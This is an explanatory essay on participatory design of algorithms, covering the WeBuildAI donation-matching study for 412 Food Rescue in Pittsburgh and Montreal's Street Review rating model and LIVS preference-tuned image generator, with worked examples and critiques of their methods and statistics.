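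### Why the charity wanted an algorithm

When a grocery shop or another donor has food that will soon expire, it calls 412 Food Rescue. A dispatcher picks a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and posts the trip on an app, where a volunteer can sign up to drive it. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place, and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20 percent of the recipient organisations received 70 percent of the donations. This imbalance was unplanned, and Lee and colleagues attribute it partly to dispatchers' tendency to think of recipients they had used recently.

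The charity wanted to spread donations more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how much extra driving this was worth. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would save volunteers time but favour richer neighbourhoods. Longer trips to poorer ones might discourage volunteers.

### Who took part

The project had 23 participants: all three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Everyone except the staff had answered an email from the charity. The researchers paid them $10 an hour for four or five sessions over a year. All three staff members finished, as did five of the recipients and five of the volunteers, but only two of the donors did, making 15 in total.

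All the participants were white except one, who was Asian, and 14 of the 16 who filled in a survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues had interviewed some of them for an earlier study, but the charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these recipients knew too little about how the deliveries worked. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. Táíwò describes this problem, in which the people most affected are seldom in the room.

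### Building a model of each person

The first step was to choose the factors the algorithm would consider. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had already studied how the charity might allocate donations fairly. From what people said in that earlier research, the *WeBuildAI* team kept the factors that came up most often and had reliable data. There were eight:

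- travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves
- access to healthy food in the clients' neighbourhood
- median income there
- the poverty rate there
- weeks since the recipient's last donation
- its total donations over three months
- whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

People had also mentioned how fast an organisation could hand out food, but the final list did not include a measure of this. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might prompt answers based on stereotypes.

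Participants then made pairwise comparisons. For each one, the software generated two hypothetical recipients with different values for each factor, and the participant chose which should get the donation. Each person answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour while thinking aloud, and 13 people later answered another 50 to 100.

The researchers then fitted a separate model for each person. It gives every factor a weight *β* and adds up the weighted values *x* to get a recipient's score:

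*s* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>k</sub>*x*<sub>k</sub>

People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model includes some random variation around each score. With the scores suitably scaled, the probability that the person prefers A to B is Φ(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best explain the person's answers.

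In an invented example with only two factors, each scaled from 0 to 1, someone's weights are −2 for travel time and 3 for poverty. Recipient A is 15 minutes away (0.25) in an area with 12 percent poverty (0.2), so it scores 0.1. Recipient B is 45 minutes away (0.75) in an area with 48 percent poverty (0.8), so it scores 0.9. From the difference of 0.8, the model predicts that this person would choose B about 79 percent of the time.

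Participants could also write their own rules by giving points to each factor. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing the rules that size shouldn't matter. The 15 people who stayed to the end then reviewed two models, one fitted to their comparisons and one built from their rules, labelled X and Y to hide which was which. They saw graphs of how each model scored recipients, and every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the person's own answers to 50 new questions. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules. Among the 14 people with full results, the fitted models matched an average of 83 percent of the new answers, and the written rules 78 percent. The fitted models' accuracy ranged from 56 percent, little better than guessing, to 94 percent.

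People sometimes expressed different opinions through the two methods. One staff member's written rules favoured poor areas, but her comparisons favoured short trips, because the questions made her think of daily operations. She chose the fitted model because she found it more practical. A man who ran a shelter and pantry chose his rules, although they matched only 76 percent of his answers and the fitted model matched 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. Neither was obviously wrong, so a model that predicts someone's choices well may still not represent what they think the policy should be.

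### Combining the models

The idea of having people's models vote for them goes back to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which already mentions the food project. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all eligible recipients. The software combines the rankings by Borda count, which gives each recipient points for its place in each ranking. With three recipients, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

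Suppose that a supermarket has bread to give away. The candidates are a nearby shelter, a distant pantry in a poor area, and an after-school club. The models of three participants rank them as follows:

| | Shelter | Pantry | Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member's points | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipient organisation's points | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Volunteer's points | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total with equal votes | 3 | 4 | 2 |
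| Total with votes weighted 46, 24 and 19 | 111 | 86 | 70 |

The pantry wins if the votes count equally. With the weights in the last row, the shelter wins easily with a total of 46 × 2 + 24 × 0 + 19 × 1 = 111, although two of the three participants put the pantry first.

In the study, all but one participant thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. They reasoned that the staff knew the whole operation, while donors had no further part in it once they had donated the food, and the donors agreed. Each group's votes were split among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the eight recipient organisations had 3. Participants accepted this arrangement freely, although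 it gave one staff member as much influence as five recipient organisations.

The software shows a dispatcher the top twelve recipients, with their Borda scores and how each group ranked them. The dispatcher makes the final choice. Almost all the participants wanted this, since a person may know things that are missing from the data.

### A simulation on past donations

To test the algorithm, Lee and colleagues ran all 23 models on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared the results with what dispatchers had done.

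| | Dispatchers | Algorithm (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per recipient | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, where every recipient gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one recipient gets them all. The algorithm spread donations much more evenly and sent somewhat more of them to poor areas, yet the typical trip was shorter. This was possible because the dispatchers had not been minimising distance either.

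However, an even spread is easy to achieve, since choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, lower than the algorithm's. It can also be unfair, because the index counts a pantry with 500 clients a month the same as an after-school programme with 20. The better evidence for the algorithm is that it did better than the dispatchers on evenness, need and distance at once.

Some of the improvement in the simulation might disappear in practice. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or didn't take the kind of food donated, but a pantry may also fail to answer the phone or have no room in its fridge, and volunteers may not want to make the trip. Nor can the comparison show how much participation contributed. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a second algorithm that used the same eight factors, with weights chosen by experts alone.

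### Fairness and trust

All the participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer preferred this approach to having the charity design an algorithm "in a closed bubble". Another, who had doubted that an algorithm could handle such complex decisions, ended up trusting it "wholeheartedly". Eight people felt more sympathy for the charity afterwards, several of them because they had found the choices difficult themselves.

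Seeing other people's models could also reduce trust. The volunteer who had worried about a closed bubble learned that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the charity less. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about travel time, but they learned that some volunteers' models gave it no more weight than recipients' needs. "I think you end up hearing from the people who care," one staff member said. Much the same self-selection affects the complaint hotlines in New York and Chicago.

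The interviews are encouraging, but the team that built the system interviewed only a small group of volunteers. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A city would also need to know whether residents who had never met the designers would trust the algorithm, and the researchers didn't ask anyone outside the project.

### What the charity adopted

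Lee and colleagues connected their software to the charity's records, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop, and *WeBuildAI* ends with use in the field as the next step. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes a later, simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee. Food Rescue Hero, the nonprofit technology platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar organisations use, made the tool widely available in 2024.

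Suggested Nonprofits first removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food. It then ranks the rest, moving up those that are near the donor or haven't had a donation for a while. The platform left out data on food insecurity because the data don't cover all the areas where its partners work. The tool's description includes no voting, personal models, or measure of income or poverty. The charity's staff had given distance and time since the last donation, the two factors that decide the ranking, the most weight in the study. The ranking no longer includes the factors the disappointed volunteer cared about. There may be good practical reasons for this, but the participants had no power to prevent it. On Arnstein's ladder, the study looked like partnership, but the deployed tool is closer to the product of consultation.

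The tool may still have made donations fairer. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that deliveries have doubled since the launch at the quarter of sites that received the fewest. Some of these sites would probably have received more anyway, since an unusually quiet period is often followed by a more normal one, and Ridge gives no comparison group. A trial would have been feasible, since 412 Food Rescue ran a randomised trial of another algorithm, which chooses the volunteers to notify about each delivery. According to *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*, that algorithm significantly increased the rate at which volunteers claimed deliveries.

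### Tests of the method in 2026

Two recent papers reanalyse preferences from 19 of the charity's stakeholders. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that add up weighted factors are too crude. These models correctly predicted 79.5 percent of the choices held back from the fitting, compared with 77.6 percent for models with squared terms. With only 45 answers per person, the simpler models were the better choice. People differed mostly in how strongly they felt about each factor, and less in which direction they wanted it to count.

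*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compared Borda voting with four other ways of combining people's views, using artificial recipients and giving each person an equal vote. By the paper's standard, someone who makes up one nineteenth of the group should agree with the final ranking on at least one nineteenth of all pairs of recipients, or about 5 percent. All five methods easily passed. The person whom the ranking represented worst agreed with it on about 58 percent of pairs, only modestly above the roughly 50 percent expected from a random ranking.

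The choice of method mattered much more when opinions were further apart. When Baharav and colleagues kept only the two factors that divided people most, the worst-represented person agreed with only about 9 percent of pairs under Borda, but 30 percent under Proportional Sequential Borda. This second method picks the Borda winner for first place, then gives less weight to the votes of the people who helped that winner most before it picks second place, and so on. In small groups that the researchers selected for even sharper disagreement, Borda often gave minorities less than their proportional share. Borda therefore suited the charity, whose participants broadly agreed, but it could be a poor choice for a divided city.

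### When none of the options is good

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) object that people choosing between given options can't express a wish for different ones. Their example is San Francisco, where families could rank any of 72 public elementary schools and an algorithm was designed to satisfy their rankings. The city introduced the system in 2011 to make access fairer and classrooms more diverse, and voted in 2018 to replace it, partly because it had failed to do either.

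Ranking schools didn't help parents who wanted something that wasn't on the list. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities for them. Families without a car couldn't realistically choose a distant school with no bus route. The rankings also reflected which schools parents had time to visit and what their friends said about them. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

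A defender of *WeBuildAI* can reply that its participants not only chose between options but also helped choose the factors and set each group's share of the vote. Robertson and Salehi themselves cite the project as an example of letting people express preferences about a system's parameters, and they accept that preference voting can build trust where people have roughly equal power. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) goes further with a method for dividing a public budget. A citizens' committee defines fields that help determine which projects get money, and each participant has a virtual budget and gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent it.

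The reply only partly succeeds. In Pittsburgh the researchers chose the final factors, and a factor can only affect which organisation gets the next carload of food. If a pantry's clients would rather have cash, a nearby grocery shop or home delivery, changing the weights of the eight factors won't provide it. Participants also couldn't use the pairwise questions to vote against having an algorithm, as Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted to do. People need to be able to raise such wishes before the comparisons begin, with somebody who has the power to act on them.

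### How far a city's problem is similar

The charity faces a problem like that of a city allocating tree inspectors or housing vouchers. There isn't enough for everybody, the same kind of decision comes up every day, and need has to be weighed against distance or cost. Well-staffed pantries that always answered the phone got more food, much as neighbourhoods that call 311 get faster repairs. The method can correct this bias if people give weight to how long a recipient has waited.

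The Pittsburgh approach would help less with a fraud model like Smart Check. Participants in Pittsburgh can say whether a model correctly predicts their own choices, but a fraud model predicts an investigator's verdict on somebody else, and a vote can't show whether past verdicts were fair. Residents could still vote on what to do with the predictions, such as how many wrongful investigations to accept. Lee and colleagues also say that people could understand the eight factors in their algorithm, but that one with hundreds of factors would need new techniques.

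The stakes and the level of conflict differ too. A pantry that loses one donation may get the next, whereas a family under investigation can lose weeks of income. Participants in Pittsburgh mostly shared the charity's aims, and Lee and colleagues thought it "virtually impossible" for anyone to gain by gaming the system, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. That seems too confident, since a large pantry could give heavy weight to the number of clients, which would help it almost every time. It wouldn't gain much with 3 votes out of 100, but a well-organised neighbourhood association that recruited hundreds of participants might.

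A city would also have to decide who votes and how much each vote counts. The charity's supporters were content to give its staff 46 percent of the votes, but Amsterdam's welfare recipients would probably not have agreed to give the fraud department that share of the votes on Smart Check.

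## Montreal's resident-trained street ratings and planning images

In Montreal, researchers and community organisations collected residents' judgements of whether streets feel welcoming. Rashid Mushkani, an urban planning researcher at the Université de Montréal, led two projects there. In Street Review, the team trained a model to predict how residents from six social groups would score photographs of streets. In LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), they used residents' choices to adjust software that generates pictures of imagined streets and parks, which planners could show at consultations. Mushkani wanted both projects to preserve disagreements among residents instead of averaging them away.

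Models that score streets from photographs predate both projects. StreetScore, for example, was trained on crowdsourced judgements about which places look safe. In *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) object that such tools often rely on preset criteria and miss differences between groups of residents.

### From interviews to 45,000 scored images

The researchers contacted more than 100 organisations, looking especially for people planners tend to overlook, such as recent immigrants and people with limited mobility. They interviewed 28 residents for 30 to 90 minutes each, asking about their favourite and least favourite public spaces and what makes a street work for them. About 46 percent of the statements by the two mobility-impaired participants concerned accessibility and safety, compared with 14 percent of those by young adults, who talked more about looks and upkeep. "Even a small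 flight of stairs means we have to turn around," said one participant, whose mother uses a wheelchair.

The interviews produced more than 600 descriptions of good and bad streets, which the researchers grouped into four criteria:

- accessibility: whether people with different physical abilities can get along and across the street
- aesthetics: cleanliness, greenery and how the street looks as a whole
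- practicality: signs, maintenance and amenities for everyday tasks
- inclusivity: whether different people feel safe, accepted and represented there

Twelve of the interviewees then rated 20 streets. Each street was shown from three viewpoints, with two photographs of each, making 120 images in total. The raters scored each image from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on every criterion. The researchers averaged the scores within six groups of two people each: LGBTQ+ residents, people with impaired mobility, older women, older men, young women and young men.

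Because 120 examples were too few to train a model, the team took 250 frames at each viewpoint while rotating the camera and gave every frame the scores of its viewpoint, which produced 15,000 labelled images. One program sorted the pixels into categories such as sidewalk, building and vegetation. A second learned to predict 28 scores from the categories and colours. These were scores on four criteria for each of the six groups, plus four overall scores. The researchers ran the model on about 45,000 images from Mapillary, a crowdsourced collection of street photographs, and mapped the results. Predicted inclusivity was higher in central districts such as Ville-Marie and Outremont than in many outer neighbourhoods.

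### Where residents disagreed

Some of the largest disagreements were about accessibility. In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) report that wheelchair users gave Place d'Armes, a square in Old Montreal, the lowest possible accessibility score because of obstructions at the kerbs, while others rated it higher. On Rue de la Commune, wheelchair users rated accessibility 1, while some LGBTQ+ participants rated it 4. Most participants liked the look of Laurier Avenue and found it inclusive, but wheelchair users criticised its poor access.

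In these cases the wheelchair users probably knew something the other raters had missed. Averaging the ratings would misdescribe the street to everyone, because a middling score would suggest a minor inconvenience where some people face a barrier and others face none.

Other disagreements could not be resolved this way, because participants could describe a street correctly and still want different things from it. LGBTQ+ participants often favoured lively streets with visible signs of welcome, such as flags, while older participants tended to rate the same streets lower because of noise and crowding.

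The criteria also conflicted. In the residents' ratings, practicality and aesthetics had a correlation of −0.05, so one score was almost no help in predicting the other. Cobblestones, for example, look attractive but are hard to cross in a wheelchair. A city that merged the four criteria into one number would have to decide how to weigh beauty against ease of movement, and people who saw only that number would not know what the city had decided.

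### What discussion changed

After rating the images alone, the twelve participants met in three groups of three to five, explained their scores to each other and agreed on shared ratings. Mushkani (2026) reports in the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI* that agreement was higher for the shared ratings on all four criteria. Agreement remained higher for aesthetics than for inclusivity.

Discussion helped most when someone had misread a photograph, for instance by overlooking a ramp. It did not remove differences that came from people's values or experiences. In a separate exercise, 17 participants ranked seven images on each of 12 criteria and showed almost no agreement about which streets were most inclusive or most practical. Ranking exaggerates some conflicts because people must put one street above another even if they think the two are equally good. It also exposes conflicts that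 a four-point scale can hide.

A shared rating could differ considerably from the average of the separate ones. For inclusivity on Vivian Avenue, the six groups' scores were 3.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.7 and 1.7, an average of 2.07, while the rating after discussion was 2.6. We can't tell from the scores alone whether people learned from each other or the more confident speakers prevailed.

Mushkani and colleagues tried a formula they call negotiative alignment on this street. It starts with equal weights for all six groups, then repeatedly gives more weight to the groups whose scores are furthest from the current result. After one round, the LGBTQ+ participants had a third of the total weight and the street's score had risen to 2.22, a little closer to the discussion's result. After the second round, the score was 2.20.

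The formula keeps an unusual opinion from disappearing, but it gives a group more influence for being unusual, whether or not the group is badly off. On Vivian Avenue, it gave the most influence to the people who found the street most welcoming. Wheelchair users facing a flight of steps would gain influence only if their scores happened to be far from everyone else's.

### What an R-squared of 0.89 measures

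Mushkani and Koseki summarise the model's accuracy with a statistic called *R*², which was 0.89 on test images. It compares the model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average score:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is a score from the residents, *ŷ* is the model's prediction and *ȳ* is the average of the residents' scores. If residents give four streets scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, guessing the average of 2.5 every time gives squared errors that add up to 5. A model that predicts 1.4, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.6 has squared errors that add up to 0.57, so its *R*² is 1 − 0.57/5, or about 0.89.

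This figure measures how closely the model reproduces a particular set of scores, not whether the streets are inclusive. If the two people in the mobility group had disliked a street for reasons that no other wheelchair user shared, reproducing their dislike perfectly could still raise the model's *R*².

Two people are a very small sample of any group. If the scores wheelchair users across Montreal would give a street had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average from two of them would typically miss the group's citywide average by about 0.6 points, on a scale where the worst and best scores are only 3 points apart.

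The test was also smaller than 15,000 images suggests. Mushkani explains in the thesis that frames from one viewpoint are near-duplicates with identical scores, so there are only 60 independent examples. The team used 70 percent of the viewpoints for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for the test. Splitting by viewpoint kept near-duplicates of training images out of the test, but left only nine viewpoints in it. Each street had three viewpoints, so if the researchers chose the nine at random, about 90 percent of them would have had a neighbour on the same street in the training data. Holding out entire streets would be a harder test and would better measure how the model performs on streets it wasn't trained on.

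The model may combine the criteria differently from the residents. In the residents' ratings, inclusivity had about the same correlation with accessibility (0.55) as with aesthetics (0.54). In the model's citywide predictions, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.64. A planner who used the maps to choose projects might therefore put too much money into making streets look nice. But part of the difference could come from the images, since the residents rated 20 streets and the model scored photographs from all over the city.

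### What photographs cannot show

A photograph of a street can't show whether men harass women there at night, how the police treat people, how noisy it is, or whether snow blocks the ramp in January. Older participants talked about poor lighting and difficult crossings, and many of these problems depend on the hour or the season. Some signs of belonging are visible but hard for software to interpret, such as a symbol that means a lot to one community and nothing to most passers-by.

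The model's design removed more information. Before predicting scores, the researchers discarded the categories for people, bicycles, vehicles and road surface, although residents had spoken about street life and about cyclists who made them feel unsafe. None of the nine remaining categories was for benches or ramps. Participants reacted strongly to greenery in their discussions, but vegetation had little influence on the predictions. Mushkani and Koseki think the number of green pixels is too simple a proxy for what people like about trees.

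Mapillary's images mostly cover main streets, and many are dark, blurred or distorted. The researchers kept the poor images so as not to lose whole areas from the map, and found that predictions were less consistent in outer neighbourhoods, where bad images were more common. Some of the low scores there may reflect worse photographs rather than worse streets, much as few 311 calls can mean that few people report problems. A check in the thesis showed that bad images explained part of the disagreement among residents, but people still disagreed about inclusivity when the pictures were clear.

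The obvious next test would be to visit streets with high and low predictions and ask the people there. Mushkani and Koseki cite a Stockholm study by Kang and colleagues, who found that safety predictions from street images often differed from residents' answers to a neighbourhood survey. Until someone makes this comparison in Montreal, the maps are more useful for suggesting where to look than for deciding what to build. The thesis similarly recommends field visits before planning decisions, and it rules out using the scores to justify surveillance or punitive enforcement.

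### Residents choose between imagined places

*LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) began with a similar process but ended with images. The researchers worked with 30 community organisations for two years. In six workshops, residents described their reactions to photographs of existing public spaces, which produced 634 concepts. The researchers and participants merged these into 35 and then into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

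To create images for comparison, groups of residents, each working with a computer scientist and an architect, wrote 440 prompts, or text descriptions of scenes. GPT-4o, a language model, generated about 2,910 more. For each prompt, the team generated up to 20 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, and kept the four that differed most.

Eighteen paid annotators then made pairwise comparisons, as the food charity's supporters had in Pittsburgh. For each of three criteria drawn at random from the six, they moved a slider towards the better of two images, with the centre meaning neutral. People in a trial had found it too difficult to judge all six criteria at once. The annotators made 42,235 comparisons, of which 37,710 were usable after the team removed incomplete answers and quality checks. The team used 35,510 of these for preference tuning, which is further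 training that makes a generator's images match people's recorded choices more closely.

### How Direct Preference Optimization works

The tuning method was Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023 for language models and others later adapted for images. Its training data are pairs with a winner, *W*, and a loser, *L*. Write *p* for the probability that the tuned model produces an image from the prompt, and *p*<sub>0</sub> for the probability that the original model does. For each pair, training tries to reduce

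loss = −log *σ*(*β* [log(*p*(*W*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*W*)) − log(*p*(*L*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*L*))]),

where *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets measures how much more the tuning has favoured the winner than the loser, compared with the original model. The loss falls as this number rises.

At the start, the tuned model is identical to the original, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. If training then makes the winner 1.5 times as likely as before and the loser 0.75 times as likely, the bracket becomes log 1.5 − log 0.75, or log 2. With *β* set to 1, *σ* gives two thirds, and the loss drops to 0.41. Further changes in the same direction reduce the loss by less and less, so the pairs that the model still gets wrong have the most effect on training.

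The number *β* controls how far the model has to move from the original to satisfy each answer. The larger *β* is, the smaller the shift needed. The LIVS team used 5,000. Such a large value makes sense because the image version of DPO estimates the ratios from how accurately each model can remove random noise added to the picture, instead of calculating the probability of the whole picture, and the differences between the models' errors are tiny.

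Nothing in the formula refers to comfort, safety or accessibility. It needs one winner per pair.

### How a majority vote removes disagreement

Each pair of images had up to three answers from the annotators, so the researchers took a majority vote. That is hard to reconcile with the project's aim of preserving disagreement. In an invented example, the left image shows a shady terrace at the top of some steps, and the right one shows a level square with fewer trees. A negative number means the left image was preferred, and a positive number means the right one was.

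| Criterion | Slider position | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | −0.1 | Left |
| Invitingness | −0.1 | Left |
| Accessibility | +0.9 | Right |
| Average of the three | +0.23 | Right |
| Majority vote, used for training | | Left |

The annotator slightly prefers the terrace on two criteria and strongly prefers the level square on the third. The vote doesn't count how strong these preferences are, so the terrace wins. Training then makes the model more likely to generate images like the terrace, including its steps, despite the annotator's concern about access.

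Because each comparison used three criteria, accessibility could decide the winner only when the other two gave different results. The training also pooled the labels from all 18 annotators, so if most of them liked steps and a few couldn't climb them, those few would have little effect on the result.

Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that the vote hides conflicts between criteria, and explain that DPO requires a single winner. They also made a useful contribution by publishing the separate ratings, which preserve disagreement that the tuned model doesn't. Other researchers can use them to try methods that keep the ratings separate.

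Avoiding the vote would not have solved every problem. The team also tuned versions of the generator on one criterion at a time, and when they asked for a shopping mall with wide aisles, ramps and accessible restrooms, the version tuned for accessibility added more stairs. The version tuned on all six criteria drew wider walkways but still had trouble with ramps. One prompt can't show how either version usually behaves, but the researchers found more generally that tuning did not reliably produce ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. A choice between two pictures can be used to train a generator to favour one of them without identifying which detail mattered.

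### One third or 70 percent

After the tuning, 25 residents compared new images from the tuned and original models. The first paper gave the total as 2,200 comparisons, which Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, corrects to 2,100. Residents preferred the tuned model 700 times and the original 300 times, and gave 1,100 neutral answers. The same result supports several headlines:

| Headline | Calculation | Result |
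|---|---|---|
| Residents preferred the tuned model | 700 ÷ 2,100 | 33% |
| Residents with a preference chose the tuned model | 700 ÷ 1,000 | 70% |
| Residents did not prefer the original | 1,800 ÷ 2,100 | 86% |
| Residents did not prefer the tuned model | 1,400 ÷ 2,100 | 67% |

All four are correct. The 70 percent shows only that the tuning pushed the images in the direction residents wanted when they noticed a difference. The 33 percent is more informative for a city wondering whether the tuned software would improve its consultations, because in most comparisons nobody said the new image was better. An honest summary would give the three original counts.

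Mushkani estimates a margin of error of about 3 percentage points around the 70 percent. That is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every comparison as independent, although the same 25 people made all of them. If each person's answers are even slightly correlated, at 0.05, the margin grows to about 5 points. The tuned model would still be clearly ahead among people with a preference.

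Mushkani treats the neutral answers as evidence. They were more common when the two images looked alike, the prompt was vague, or the criterion depended on information that wasn't in the picture. People gave more neutral answers about inclusivity and diversity than about comfort. Residents' prompts led to fewer neutral answers than GPT-4o's, perhaps because residents described more specific places. If people often can't tell which of two squares is more inclusive, a planner shouldn't claim that the software has learned to draw inclusive squares.

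The centre of the slider had several meanings. The annotation guide told people to use it if both images suited the criterion equally well or if neither did, and tired people may have chosen it too. The difference between liking both places and wanting to avoid both matters to a planner, and Robertson and Salehi's concern about people who dislike every option applies here. The guide also warned that central positions "provide no distinct preference data", which may have discouraged some annotators from using them. Separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell" would make the neutral answers much more useful.

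Familiarity with the project may also have influenced the result. Most participants leaned towards the tuned model, but two who joined after the workshops where the criteria were chosen rated the models about equally. Although two people are too few to prove much, a city would want to test the images on residents who had no part in making them, since most people at a consultation would be in that position.

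### Police as a picture of safety

An image generator prompted for a safe street may add police officers or security guards. Mushkani reports this as a harm that the preference scores didn't capture, but gives no figure for how often it happened.

In the Street Review interviews, some participants associated a police presence with reassurance and others with exclusion or discrimination. An older woman who worries about robbery may see the officer in the picture and expect help, while a young black man whom the police have repeatedly stopped may expect to be questioned. Both want the street to be safe, but they disagree about whether the officer makes it safe, so a police presence works as a proxy for safety only for her.

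Collecting more votes wouldn't settle this. If 60 percent of residents preferred the image with police, tuning would push the generator towards drawing officers whenever someone asked for safety, and the other 40 percent would still see a threat in pictures that planners had labelled safe. The annotators' ratings couldn't reliably reveal the problem either, because their guide required them to judge the space and disregard any people or animals in it, which was a reasonable rule for comparing benches and paths.

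A planner could prompt an image generator for a safe street with street lights or clear lines of sight instead of police. This avoids one assumption about safety but makes others, so it would be better to show people several versions and ask what makes each feel safe or unsafe. Mushkani's wider proposal for a Right to AI would let cities use generated images for early ideas and discussion if they label them as synthetic, but not as evidence of public support.

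### Twelve raters and one research team

The projects required a lot of time from a small number of people. Annotators in LIVS spent around four hours on each batch of 750 comparisons, and some participants in Street Review dropped out. Long involvement let residents discuss their reasons and choose the criteria, which would be hard to do in an online survey with thousands of respondents. It also meant that 12 people supplied all the scores for a map of a city of about 2 million.

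The group labels are another weakness. The researchers moved from four groups to six because the first set hid overlaps, such as older women with impaired mobility, but the six groups are still crude. Two of the raters whose scores differed most from the others' were disabled women from ethnic minorities, one of them a senior. With so few people, nobody can tell whether disability, race, age or personal taste explains the difference. Yet a map titled "mobility-impaired" presents two people's views as those of everyone in the city with impaired mobility.

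A single score for everybody would have been worse, because it would have hidden the problem at Place d'Armes. Group scores are a useful warning that an average may be wrong for someone, but a city would need many more raters before it could treat them as a measurement of what a group thinks. The researchers also deliberately recruited marginalised residents and had no comparison group from the majority, so even the overall scores don't represent Montreal as a whole.

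Mushkani is an author of every study described here of these two projects, and several reuse the same ratings, so they don't confirm one another as independent studies would. The team has made its data and the Street Review code public so others can repeat the analysis, but a new team with new raters would provide a stronger test. Residents set the criteria and wrote many of the prompts, and the researchers chose to use a majority vote and selected the technical methods. Mushkani and Koseki suggest how planners might use the maps, but they don't report that the city has redesigned any street as a result.

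### Reporting a harmful image

The tuning gave residents no way to correct a bad image after the project ended. *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes that communities file "visual bug reports" together, with the prompt, the images, the place and a description of who is harmed and how. Recourse usually means that a person who receives an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan, can find out how to change it. Mushkani makes it collective because a picture of a neighbourhood without any of its immigrant residents harms a whole group, much as a biased ranking of places does.

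A formula decides when the city must act:

*M* = *s* × (1 − e<sup>−*n*/*τ*</sup>) × *r* × *q*

In the formula, *s* is the severity of the harm, *n* is the number of people reporting it, *q* is the quality of their evidence, and *r* is how representative the reporters are. The value *τ* sets how quickly extra reports stop adding to the score. All except *n* and *τ* run from 0 to 1. If *M* reaches a threshold, the city has to fix the problem.

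In an example where *τ* is 10 and the threshold is 0.12, 20 people report a fairly serious harm (*s* = 0.8) with decent evidence (*q* = 0.7), and they are moderately representative (*r* = 0.5). The score is 0.24, so the city must act. Another 20 reporters would raise it only to 0.27. If the original 20 were much less representative (*r* = 0.2), their score would be 0.10 and the city could wait. The formula makes it hard for a well-organised group to force the city to act by numbers alone.

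The score could also fail the people it is meant for. Suppose three wheelchair users report images that repeatedly leave out ramps, with severity and evidence both at 0.9. If *r* is 0.5, the score is only 0.10. And *r* may well be low, since Mushkani defines it by how closely the reporters match the population. The three users look unrepresentative of the whole city, but they could be perfectly representative of the people affected, in which case *r* would be 1 and the score would be 0.21. The city would have to specify which population it meant.

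Once a report passes, there are four possible repairs. Mushkani simulated 240 reports to compare them:

| Repair | What changes | Median time to fix | Problem returned within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-prompt | Adds words to the request, such as "universal design features" | 2.1 days | 38% |
| Negative prompt | Tells the software what to leave out | 3.4 days | 21% |
| Dataset edit | Adds missing kinds of scenes or people to the training data | 13.5 days | 18% |
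| Reward-model tweak | Retunes the generator's preferences | 21.9 days | 18% |

The reports and repairs were all simulated. The simulation shows what the trade-offs would be if quick fixes were less durable, which is plausible because changing a prompt doesn't change the model. The threshold of 0.12 caught 75 percent of the simulated reports that deserved action, and 93 percent of the reports it flagged deserved it. But the simulation determined which reports deserved action, and in a real city people would often disagree about that.

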